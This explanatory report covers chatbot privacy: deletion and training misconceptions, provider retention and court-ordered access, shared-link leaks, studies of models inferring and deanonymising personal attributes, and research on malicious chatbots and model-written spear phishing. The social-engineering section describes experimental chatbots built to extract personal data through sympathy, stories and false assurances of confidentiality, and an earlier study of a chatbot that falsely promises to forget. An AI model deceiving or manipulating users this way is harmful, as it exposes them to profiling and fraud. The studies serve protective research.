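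Many users also misunderstand deletion. In the British survey, 76.4% expected a deleted chat history to be permanently erased immediately, but OpenAI's standard period is up to 30 days. About 43% thought that deleting their chats would also remove what the model had learned from them, either at once or within days. While 54.0% correctly said that opting out of training would stop future use but leave past learning in place, 36.0% thought it would remove the past learning too, and 10.0% thought it would do nothing.

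In Zou's survey, people who knew about a platform's training policy were more likely to protect themselves, while concern about privacy made much less difference. This supports the view that users need better information, but a survey can't show that knowing the policy caused people to act. Someone who already wants to opt out will probably learn the policy while looking for the setting.

The British results suggest that knowing about a protection often isn't enough to make people use it. Of the 211 participants, 15 (7.1%) had opted out of training. At least two-thirds of the 61 who knew they could opt out hadn't done so. (The paper says three-quarters but gives a count of 41, which is 67%.) On average, participants had taken 1.4 of the eight protective steps listed, most commonly deleting their chat history (31.3%).

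Some of this inaction may be reasonable. Nearly three-quarters of participants were unconcerned or only slightly concerned about their chats being used for training, while 63.0% were quite or very concerned about hackers leaking a chat database. Opting out of training does little to protect against hackers, because the company still stores the chats. Leaving out personal details helps, but several participants found it made the answers too generic to be useful.

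For others, the need for support outweighs the risk. The participants Vecchione and colleagues followed often understood the risks but continued anyway, because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden their friends. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate an online service offered, so more information about data retention wouldn't have made therapy an option.

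The timing of privacy information may matter as well as its content. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) observed ten students who gave privacy little thought until a panel about it appeared during the chat. They then took more care, sometimes using the panel's tools and sometimes editing messages themselves. A supervised session with ten students can't show how long the effect would last at home, where people quickly learn to dismiss notices.

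### A chatbot that promises to forget

People sometimes confide in strangers on trains because they don't expect to meet them again. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether the same effect applies to chatbots. The study randomly assigned 127 Americans to one of two chatbots. One introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation. The other was a friendly companion that would remember the conversation and get to know the user, and displayed the user's first conversation above their second.

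Each participant had two short conversations about a day apart, one on hobbies and tastes and the other on loneliness and lost relationships. Half had the emotional conversation first. Both chatbots asked the same questions, and GPT-4o wrote only the short acknowledgements between questions.

When the emotional questions came first, participants were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion (about 5.9 out of 7 against 5.2). When they had discussed hobbies the day before, their comfort did not differ significantly between the two. In that order, people enjoyed the emotional conversation more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77) and were keener to keep using it. Some participants said the companion's personal questions felt intrusive without an easier conversation first.

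The promise to forget had a less certain effect on what people wrote. In the emotional conversations, they wrote an average of 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Reported honesty was also about the same. The chatbots also described the relationship differently, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the greater comfort came from the promise alone.

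The promise was also untrue. The researchers logged every message to both chatbots to count words and fix technical problems, although they say they didn't inspect what people wrote. They had ethical approval, and the logging was harmless enough, but participants couldn't tell from the conversation that their messages were being logged. An assistant's statement that it won't remember may be true of its memory feature even if the provider keeps logs. A malicious operator could easily put the same reassurance in a system prompt.

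### What providers keep, read and use

In 2025, a study led by Jennifer King of Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. In September 2026, ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store conversations for varying periods and use them for training, although users can delete past chats and turn some features off. King told ABC News that outsiders can't see what companies remove from chats before training on them.

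How long a company keeps chats depends on the company, the user's settings and what the user typed. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could keep chats for up to five years if users allowed training, compared with 30 days after deletion if they didn't. ABC News found that company policies also allow flagged chats to be kept longer for legal purposes. Companies can therefore keep some chats past the usual period even when the user has chosen the strictest settings.

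**Human review.** Staff or contractors may read a small proportion of chats to check quality or investigate misuse. In 2025, Google told Gemini users in its privacy notice that it could keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user had deleted their activity. Separating a chat from an account protects the user less when the text contains identifying details, such as that they are a freelance illustrator with MS and a late tax bill.

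Users seem to mind human review more than most other practices. When Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions, they put the highest value on keeping human reviewers out of their chats, at $11.20 a month, more than on keeping their chats out of training. Because the choices were hypothetical, actual customers might pay less. The result still suggests that people value privacy from human readers more than any other part of perceived confidentiality.

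Advertising practices have changed more than training practices since the Stanford comparison. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to personalise advertisements and other content. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US, chosen partly by the topic of the conversation. It said that advertisers wouldn't see the chats. Just over half the participants in the British survey had been quite or very concerned about a company selling insights from health chats to advertisers, compared with 9% for training. The system OpenAI describes is milder than that, because OpenAI itself matches advertisements to conversations. The illustrator might still be unhappy to see an advertisement prompted by her illness, particularly if someone else could see her screen.

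**Safety monitoring and reports to police.** Providers use software to look for dangerous or prohibited conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it passed chats about planned violence against others to a small team of reviewers, who could refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It said it wasn't referring self-harm cases at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. Therapists also break confidentiality in some emergencies, but unlike chatbot providers, they otherwise have a professional duty to maintain it.

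Administrators of workplace accounts can also sometimes see chats and files, depending on the service, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Tech Times UK. The illustrator works for herself, but an employee who asked about the same diagnosis from an office account could be revealing it to their employer.

Temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, reduce some of these risks. King recommends them because companies may use them less for training. She also told the Post that users can't be sure a chat is totally private unless they use a temporary chat in a browser that isn't tracking them.

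### Courts and compelled access

A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its journalism in training, and wanted to examine ChatGPT's output for evidence. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats that ordinary users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and said that the order excluded business and education customers on certain plans. The obligation to preserve new data ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

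The users affected by the order weren't parties to the case, and nobody suspected them of anything. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data. But the order temporarily stopped deletion from working as OpenAI had described, and even users who read the settings carefully couldn't have known this in advance.

More often, a court obtains chats because they concern someone in the case. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes The Washington Post's description of chatbot companies as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". The Post's reporters found chat logs in the public court records of a dozen recent proceedings over two years. In many of them, investigators or opponents had taken the transcripts from the user's own device, which the provider could not have prevented by keeping the chats confidential.

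If a chat concerns legal advice, the user may try to keep it out of court by claiming privilege. In the US, **attorney-client privilege** protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The **work product doctrine** protects material prepared for litigation. Until 2026 it was unclear how either applied to chatbot conversations.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner created the documents recording these conversations after receiving a grand jury subpoena. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the FBI seized about 31 of them while searching his home, and that neither the judge nor the parties could identify an earlier case on the issue.

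Judge Rakoff held that Heppner's conversations with Claude weren't privileged, according to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026). Claude isn't a lawyer, and the judge also held that the conversations weren't confidential, citing Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to collect chats, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The judge accepted that Heppner expected litigation, had used information from his lawyers, and had intended to share the results with them and did so, but sending them the documents afterwards didn't make the documents privileged.

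The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy (Steptoe, 2026). The judge left open whether the result might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore warns against treating the decision as a rule that using AI automatically waives privilege, and argues that the court applied existing principles to unfavourable facts.

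In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also decided in February 2026, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. It refused to make a woman representing herself in a civil case hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the two decisions. They conflict less than they first seem to. Someone without a lawyer can prepare her own work product, whereas Heppner had lawyers, and they hadn't asked him to prepare his. People also generally lose work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and the Michigan court regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom she had disclosed something.

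The two rulings still differ in their reasoning about whether typing something into a chatbot resembles telling a third party. Both come from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them. Neither would help the illustrator much, because her letter to the tax office isn't a confidential request to a lawyer and she isn't preparing for a lawsuit. If she later had a dispute over her taxes or her divorce, an opponent could try to obtain the chat without having to overcome a legal privilege.

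### Shared links and accidental publication

Users can also publish their chats by mistake. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let people create a link to a conversation, and anyone who opens the link can read the whole transcript. If the illustrator sent her sister a link to get help checking the tax letter, the transcript would include the message containing the illustrator's bank password.

In 2025, researchers discovered that search engines had indexed many of these pages and that public web archives had saved copies. After a public backlash, the companies worked to remove the links from search results. In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (*Chatbot Confessions*, 2026) collected shared conversations from the three services, and they analysed 100,342 of them. They removed the assistants' replies, replaced recognisable details such as email addresses with coded labels, and ran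 a language model on their own computer to look for private information in what users had written.

The software found private information in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. It classed most of the 9,623 separate issues as low risk, such as a location that couldn't identify anyone by itself, but rated 20.6% as high risk and 2.6% as critical. Health was involved in 327 issues, finances in 447, and passwords or other means of access in 250, where a thief could get into an account with just one password that still worked.

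The rate also varied widely between services. About 7% of the ChatGPT conversations had an issue, compared with 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. ChatGPT supplied 87,035 of the conversations, so its rate largely determines the overall rate. People may share different kinds of work from each service, so the difference doesn't show that Copilot draws out more personal information.

Mollaeefar and colleagues consider 8.1% a lower bound because people had chosen to share these chats and presumably kept more sensitive ones to themselves. That seems likely, although people who share chats may also differ from those who never do. The researchers' accuracy check also suggests the figure is low. Three privacy experts reviewed 200 conversations and, by majority vote, found private information in 31 of the 117 where the software had found none. If the software missed private information at anything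 like that rate across the whole collection, the true share would be well above 8.1%. However, the 200 conversations weren't a simple random sample, so calculating a new total from them would be unwise. The software also flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, which probably inflates the largest category.

Longer conversations contained more private information. Among the 2,036 that were long enough for the software to process in several pieces, 20% had a privacy issue. Of the disclosures in those conversations, 60% came in the last quarter of the user's messages. This could mean that people open up as they grow comfortable. The researchers acknowledge that people may also give general background first and specific details later, when they want a finished document. A user drafting a letter might add the name, address and account number at the end, even if the assistant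 was unfriendly.

The links in the study no longer work, but the problem has recurred elsewhere. In July 2026 people found shared Claude conversations in Google's search results, according to Tech Times UK. The users had deliberately created links to those conversations, but they may have expected that only the person they sent a link to could read it. The links were closer to unlisted web pages.

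### Common beliefs compared with the facts

The table covers consumer accounts in late 2026. Workplace accounts often have different terms, and so do products built by other operators.

| Common belief | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody else can read my chats. | The provider stores them, and staff or contractors may read some. Anyone with access to the account or an unlocked device may be able to read them too. |
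| A chat ends when I close it. | An ordinary ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it. |
| Deleting a chat erases it immediately. | ChatGPT normally allows up to 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. Saved memories may need separate deletion. |
| Opting out removes my past chats from the model. | It applies to future training. The model keeps what it has already learned. |
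| An assistant that says it will forget me keeps no record. | The provider or operator may still log the conversation. |
| Health-privacy law protects what I say about my health. | HIPAA doesn't generally cover general-purpose chatbots, even when they give health advice. |
| Advertisers have nothing to do with my chats. | Some companies use conversations to choose advertisements. OpenAI says it doesn't show the chats to advertisers. |
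| The police would only see a chat if they asked for it. | OpenAI may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others on its own initiative. |
| Asking about my court case is like asking a lawyer. | The judge in *Heppner* found no privilege. The court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* protected a self-represented person's work product. |
| Only the person I send a share link to can read it. | Anyone with a working link may be able to open it, and search engines have indexed such pages. |

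## What can be inferred from ordinary conversation

Anyone who obtains the illustrator's chats, such as a thief or an opponent in court, can infer facts about her that she never typed. Inferring personal attributes from text used to take a patient human reader. Language models now do it cheaply, so someone with a million stolen conversations could profile every user rather than just a few.

### From remarks to a short list

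Inference starts with a cue, a detail more common among some people than others. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Melbourne is known for this traffic manoeuvre, and GPT-4 named the city from the remark. Such cues lead to a guess for each attribute, such as city, age or occupation. Combining the guesses then rules people out until only a few remain.

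Suppose the illustrator lives in a city of 800,000 people, and a reader of her chats already knows which city. Over a few weeks she makes three remarks that have nothing to do with her tax or her health (the proportions are invented):

- The tram works have closed her street again. About 1 in 20 residents live on the affected streets.
- She asks which white ink covers watercolour best in a picture book. The reader guesses that she is a professional illustrator, like 1 in 1,000 residents.
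- She is left-handed and keeps smudging the ink. About 1 in 10 people are left-handed.

The first remark leaves 40,000 people, the second leaves 40 and the third leaves four:

800,000 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 4

This multiplication assumes that the three facts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probability of the others. The digital rights group EFF makes the same point about combining facts, and gives birthday and gender as an independent pair. The illustrator's facts, however, may be related. If the streets near the tram works have cheap studios, and 1 in 5 of the city's 800 illustrators live there, the list grows to 16. An exact calculation would use the proportion of illustrators who live on those streets, then the proportion of that group who are left-handed.

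The guesses can also be wrong. A parent making a birthday present might ask the same question about ink. The list would then leave her out, and the reader might attribute her diagnosis to someone else.

A few personal details can narrow real data just as quickly. In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), V. Teague describes searching for herself in an Australian health dataset of nearly three million people. Her sex and year of birth matched 17,310 records. Adding her two children's years of birth cut these to 59, and adding her home state cut them to 23. No record matched the children's exact birthdates, so she wasn't in the dataset, but she would have been easy to find if she had been. People are easier still to identify within a small area. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), 44% of Americans are the only person of their sex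 and age in years on their census block.

### Reddit comments and early chat logs

Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit comments. They collected 520 profiles containing 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes by hand, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

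The researchers assigned the labels using their own judgement, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could have been wrong. They also chose forums where people were likely to mention personal attributes, and scored only the labels they were fairly certain of. A typical request for help with a spreadsheet would give a model much less information about the user.

The anonymisation test matters more for users. A commercial tool removed names, places, ages, dates and similar details from the comments, but GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. The tool helped most with the attributes that human readers found easiest to infer, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest attributes, where the cues were more likely to be slang or context, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

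*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for sharing what they wrote. A commercial detector found identifying details in over 70% of the conversations, even though the collection's curators had already tried to remove them. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject that these detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. For example, the detector flagged nothing when a user asked how much cannabis to put in a drink.

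The 70% figure is not directly comparable with the 8.1% that Mollaeefar and colleagues found in shared chats, because the two studies counted different things. The WildChat detector flagged any name of a person or organisation, including characters in the many stories users asked for. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted to hide their activity from OpenAI. The more useful finding is that a conversation can pass a check for identifiers and still contain something its author would hate others to read.

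### Simulated mental health conversations

Neither study could check a model's guesses against a full and accurate description of the person. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating the users in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They drew 240 profiles from a large US health survey, 80 at each of three levels of psychological distress. Each profile had up to 21 attributes, including age, occupation, depression and counselling history.

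Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each user and GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profile. The researchers told the simulated user to treat personal information as private by default, to write briefly and to stay vague when something felt too sensitive. A licensed psychotherapist on the team helped design these instructions. The conversations averaged about 12 user messages. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript, again without the profile, and ranked up to three guesses for each attribute it found evidence about.

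The model made guesses for 2,166 of the 5,040 possible attributes, or 43%. When it guessed, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Multiplying each accuracy by 43% gives the paper's main result, that 33% to 41% of a profile, or about seven to eight and a half attributes, could be recovered from one conversation. In the worst case the model recovered 15 attributes, describing a married 43-year-old health practitioner and parent with anxiety and depression.

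The accuracy figures are higher than the recovery figures because they leave out the 57% of attributes for which the model made no guess. Wang and colleagues also count an attribute whether the simulated user stated it or only hinted at it, and they note that users tended to state facts such as age and marital status outright. The study therefore measures what a reader could learn from the conversation, but not how much of that had to be inferred.

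Allowing three guesses is also generous when an attribute has few possible values. The distress score has only three levels, so a model that lists all three is always right. Accuracy on this score was 99.6% within three guesses but 64.8% on the first. The first-guess figure is still nearly double what blind guessing would achieve, which is about a third because the groups are equal in size. The paper gives no blind-guessing baseline for the other attributes.

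The model correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 108. This count allows three guesses and includes unremarkable answers, such as that someone isn't receiving counselling. But the results are similar under a stricter count. The model identified the user's current or past mental health conditions on its first guess in about 222 conversations. The conversations were about mental health, which makes this less surprising.

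The largest doubt is whether real people would reveal the same things. Wang and colleagues compared their simulated conversations with HOPE, a collection of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence about an average of 9.03 attributes per simulated conversation and 9.11 per real one. However, how often it found evidence about a given attribute differed significantly for 17 of the 21 attributes. The table shows, for some of the attributes, the share of conversations in which the model found evidence.

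| Attribute | Simulated conversations | Real counselling sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Education | 27.9% | 59.9% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |

The totals are therefore similar only because two large differences cancel out. The simulated users revealed too much about their mental health, despite their instructions, and too little about who they were. HOPE is also an imperfect standard, because its clients were talking to human counsellors and it has no profiles to check the guesses against. If real chatbot users resemble HOPE's clients, the study overstates how much a conversation exposes about mental health and understates how much it helps a reader work out who is talking.

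Exposure barely varied with the user's level of distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more, so one short conversation may expose almost as much as a much longer one.

### Real chat histories

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age group, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. They then asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to guess the three attributes from the remaining messages.

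The model's guesses were scored with F1, which combines how often they were right with how many people in each group the model found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer. It scored 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.52, and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.23. For at least half the people whose gender or country it settled on correctly, it needed only the first 5% of their messages.

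The age result is weaker than it looks, since a simpler statistical classifier scored 0.48. The country result may also depend partly on details that an anonymiser would normally remove. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names. Brazilians were easy to recognise in any case because they wrote in Portuguese.

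The model often relied on stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as American, and it misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. It correctly identified only 53% of the Pakistani users and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A woman who asks about Linux might therefore keep her gender private by accident, but an advertiser or insurer relying on the guess would treat her as a man.

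People may mind accurate guesses less than these results suggest they should. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. They rated 77.2% as accurate and were more often curious than upset. However, some of the inferences described personality or habits, and people can easily agree with broad statements about themselves.

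Fourteen of the 18 participants were still uncomfortable with at least one inference, and 10.2% of the inferences were inaccurate and also made participants uncomfortable. One participant objected that the system had turned a single request into a pattern of behaviour. Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences (2.58 out of 5) than with the AI company doing so (3.75). An assistant with persistent memory can keep adding to such inferences over many conversations.

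### Why leaving out a name isn't enough

The calculation that reduced 800,000 people to four did not use the illustrator's name. Withholding her name stops someone from searching for it, but they can still use her other remarks to narrow down who she is. It also hides little from the provider, which may already have her name or email address from her account.

Models with web search can sometimes identify a person by name from a profile. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li matched interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published without names, to the scientists' own papers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) repeated the attempt on 33 of the scientists, but the matches had to be judged by hand and the true success rate is uncertain. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of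 them with people in other kinds of work. They found only 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks, and nobody has confirmed the identities.

To measure how often models can identify an interviewee, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them. The researchers then masked names, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. That percentage doesn't apply to ordinary users, many of whom have little about them online, but it shows that masking these details gives weak protection to people who are already identifiable, because a job, a project and a period of time can be enough to identify them.

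Users are also poor at spotting these clues. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) asked 240 Americans what a model could infer from short pieces of text, and their answers were only slightly better than chance. The study then told them the correct answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. The rewrites worked 28% of the time. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach. Making the text more general or ambiguous worked better.

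"Do not share your name" is therefore reasonable but incomplete advice. Users would do better to leave out details the task doesn't need and make the rest less specific, starting with the rarest. If the illustrator asked about white ink for "a painting" instead of a picture book, the reader might conclude only that she paints, as perhaps 1 in 50 residents do. The same multiplication would then leave 80 candidates instead of four, and the advice about ink would probably be just as good. This is harder when the rare detail is the reason for asking. A question about managing MS has to mention MS, so she can most usefully change the ordinary details around it, such as her street, her job and the month of her diagnosis.

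## How assistants are used for social engineering

The illustrator can avoid mentioning her picture book by asking about white ink for "a painting", but this helps little if the assistant asks what the painting is for and she tells it. An honest assistant might ask to give better advice, but a criminal could also build a chatbot that asks such questions and use her answers to deceive her.

### A chatbot built to collect personal information

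Zhan and colleagues built chatbots of this kind and tested them on people. They wrote four sets of standing instructions:

- The benign chatbot simply held a conversation.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn.
- The benefit-first chatbot dealt with the user's request and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also helped and then asked, but it added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

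The researchers ran each set on three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3), which made 12 chatbots. The analysis covered 502 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any topic, received $4 for about 20 minutes, and learned the real purpose only at the end. Software then searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and counted every item it found. One researcher checked 60 conversations by hand and largely agreed with the software (Cohen's kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

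The direct and benefit-first chatbots collected the most items, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly fewer than either, but significantly more than the benign one, which got almost nothing from most people.

The chatbots rank differently on trust and honesty. Participants saw the direct and benefit-first chatbots as greater privacy risks than the reciprocal and benign ones, and more often reported giving them false or incomplete information. They trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report lying to it.

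Participants might also have misreported whether they lied, so the researchers compared some answers with details Prolific already held. Of the 41 people who admitted giving false data and whose answers could be checked, 40 had done so. Of the 20 who said they had been honest, 17 had given matching details. The last column of the table shows which chatbots the 40 people confirmed to have given false data had talked to.

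| Chatbot | Personal items collected | Trust compared with the benign chatbot | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | No significant difference | 4 |
| Benefit-first | Most, level with direct | Lower | 17 |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-first | Lower | 16 |

People lied to the reciprocal chatbot about as rarely as they lied to the benign one. That tie understates how well the reciprocal chatbot did, because the benign chatbot rarely asked for anything and so gave people little reason to lie, while the reciprocal chatbot asked for personal data about as often as the other two malicious ones.

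Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective because the data it obtained was more truthful and people were less aware of the risk. Their introduction could give the impression that it also collected the most data, but their results show that it didn't. The paper doesn't report how many true items each chatbot obtained, so the direct one may still have collected more of them. Whether a thief would prefer the reciprocal strategy depends on the crime. Someone compiling a list of a million names can tolerate some false ones, but someone planning to impersonate the illustrator's tax office needs her real details.

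The experiment is also weaker evidence about the effect of warmth than it first appears. The reciprocal chatbot differed from the benign one both in its manner and in asking questions, so the questions alone may explain why it collected more information. The benefit-first chatbot is a better comparison because it also helped people and then asked questions. The reciprocal chatbot added sympathy, stories and promises of confidentiality to that approach. It collected fewer items of information, but people lied to it less and saw less risk. This fits the earlier evidence that warmth has little effect on how much the average person discloses. Warmth may help an attacker mainly by preventing suspicion.

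The relevance of the questions probably mattered too. When one participant asked for advice about changing jobs, the benefit-first chatbot asked for their name and age. The participant had expected questions about their skills and had to repeat the request to return to the subject. People showed discomfort with the questions in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% with the benefit-first one. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot's questions, which stayed close to the subject, though a few people found its stories inauthentic.

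A web form collected much less personal information than the chatbots did. The researchers invited another 50 people to enter personal details in return for a more personalised chat, and only 12 (24%) entered anything. The three who completed every field all gave false information. The two groups chosen for comparison used the benefit-first and reciprocal chatbots running on the largest model, and 39 of 40 and 40 of 43 people, respectively, disclosed something.

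This comparison, the source of the claim that over 90% of people disclosed data to the malicious chatbots, is biased in the chatbots' favor. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, while people who didn't want to answer a chatbot's question had to ignore it or refuse. The comparison also used the two most successful chatbot groups, and the 50 people who saw the form weren't part of the original random assignment. A King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), says that malicious chatbots can get up to 12.5 times more information. The paper's text doesn't give that ratio, and a large multiple is easy to reach when the benign chatbot collects almost nothing.

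The results come from paid participants who each had one short conversation on a university's computers and may have trusted the researchers. The models are also old. Mistral 7B often stopped asking for personal data after the first few exchanges. The larger Llama model collected more data than either of the small models, but it annoyed some people by asking several questions at once. A current model would probably follow its instructions for longer and more tactfully, though it might also be more likely to refuse them.

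Most of what people disclosed wasn't very sensitive. They most often shared their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They shared health conditions and income less often. The count gave each item equal weight, however sensitive.

### How a disclosed fact makes a lie believable

A fraudulent message needs an invented story that explains why the sender is writing and why the recipient should act. Security researchers call this story a pretext, and the illustrator's chat contains material for several.

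She owes tax and has just asked for more time, so a message about her late return would seem like the reply she is expecting. If it mentioned her request, she might take that as proof that it came from the tax office, since she thinks no one else knows. Her MS could make an offer of help from an unfamiliar patient charity seem natural, and her tiredness makes her less likely to check it. A fraudster could also impersonate her husband, who has left, or use his departure as an excuse for an urgent message about a joint account.

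Language models can write spear phishing emails from only a few facts about the target. These are deceptive messages, tailored to the recipient, that try to get them to hand over information or open a harmful link. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used language models to write about 18,000 such emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, drawing on each person's location, relationships, interests, mood or recent events. Ten to 15 posts gave the models enough to work with. A typical email used only one or two facts about the target, fewer than the illustrator's first message to her assistant contains, and the model made up the rest.

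People found these emails less suspicious than a collection of real phishing emails, but the researchers didn't send them to the targets, so the study doesn't show how many would have clicked. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an older experiment on how relationships affect behaviour, in which using information from a person's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%.

Extra detail makes a phishing email more persuasive only if it's the right kind of detail. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails to them using four levels of detail. When the emails mentioned only the workplace, workers said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses. Adding the worker's name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding their responsibilities made no difference (36.3%). Adding a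 colleague's name and a shared project raised it to 43.0%.

Participants knew that all the emails were fake, so these results are stated intentions, and people reading a busy inbox may behave differently. They explained that personal details often made an email convincing, but that mistakes gave it away. One email, for example, told a participant to bring lesson plans, though the participant's job didn't involve any. Among people who wouldn't have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest, so a security team might take longer to hear about a more personal email.

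### Targeted phishing in practice

Much better evidence about behaviour comes from a German university that let researchers send its staff phishing emails as part of security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, began with 7,741 email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For most of these people, language models summarised the information and wrote a personalised email. A phishing expert wrote to another 100, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email. Everyone else received a generic email, written either by a person or by a model.

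| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because people with no public information received only generic emails and seem to have been harder to fool. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and how much information was available. Compared with the simple average of those results, about 5.9%, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.7.

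More information didn't make the emails more effective. The click rate was over 12% among people with small or medium-sized profiles, but about 6% among those with the largest. When the models had more material, they tended to paraphrase it and lose the specific details that made an email personal. The human expert had the same information and did much better, although that result is based on only 24 clicks.

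The models' advantage was cost. Each personalised email cost about three cents, including the search, and took 45 seconds to produce on one graphics processor. At that price, an attacker can afford to fail nine times out of ten. A click gets the attacker past the first obstacle, but the victim may still notice something wrong on the page that opens before anything is stolen.

Humans may not keep their lead over AI in writing phishing emails, and one experiment found no such lead. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 people in four groups. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails with human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate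 difference between the experts' emails and the automated ones. Czybik and colleagues used small models run on their own computers, which may explain some of the gap they found.

Click rates also depend heavily on who receives the emails. When Heiding and Reuters tested chatbot-written scam emails on 108 older American volunteers, about 11% clicked (Carrier Management, 2025). The university staff had received security training and a warning that phishing emails were coming, so they were probably harder to deceive than the public. Comparing emails within an experiment is therefore safer than treating either 10% or 54% as the normal success rate.

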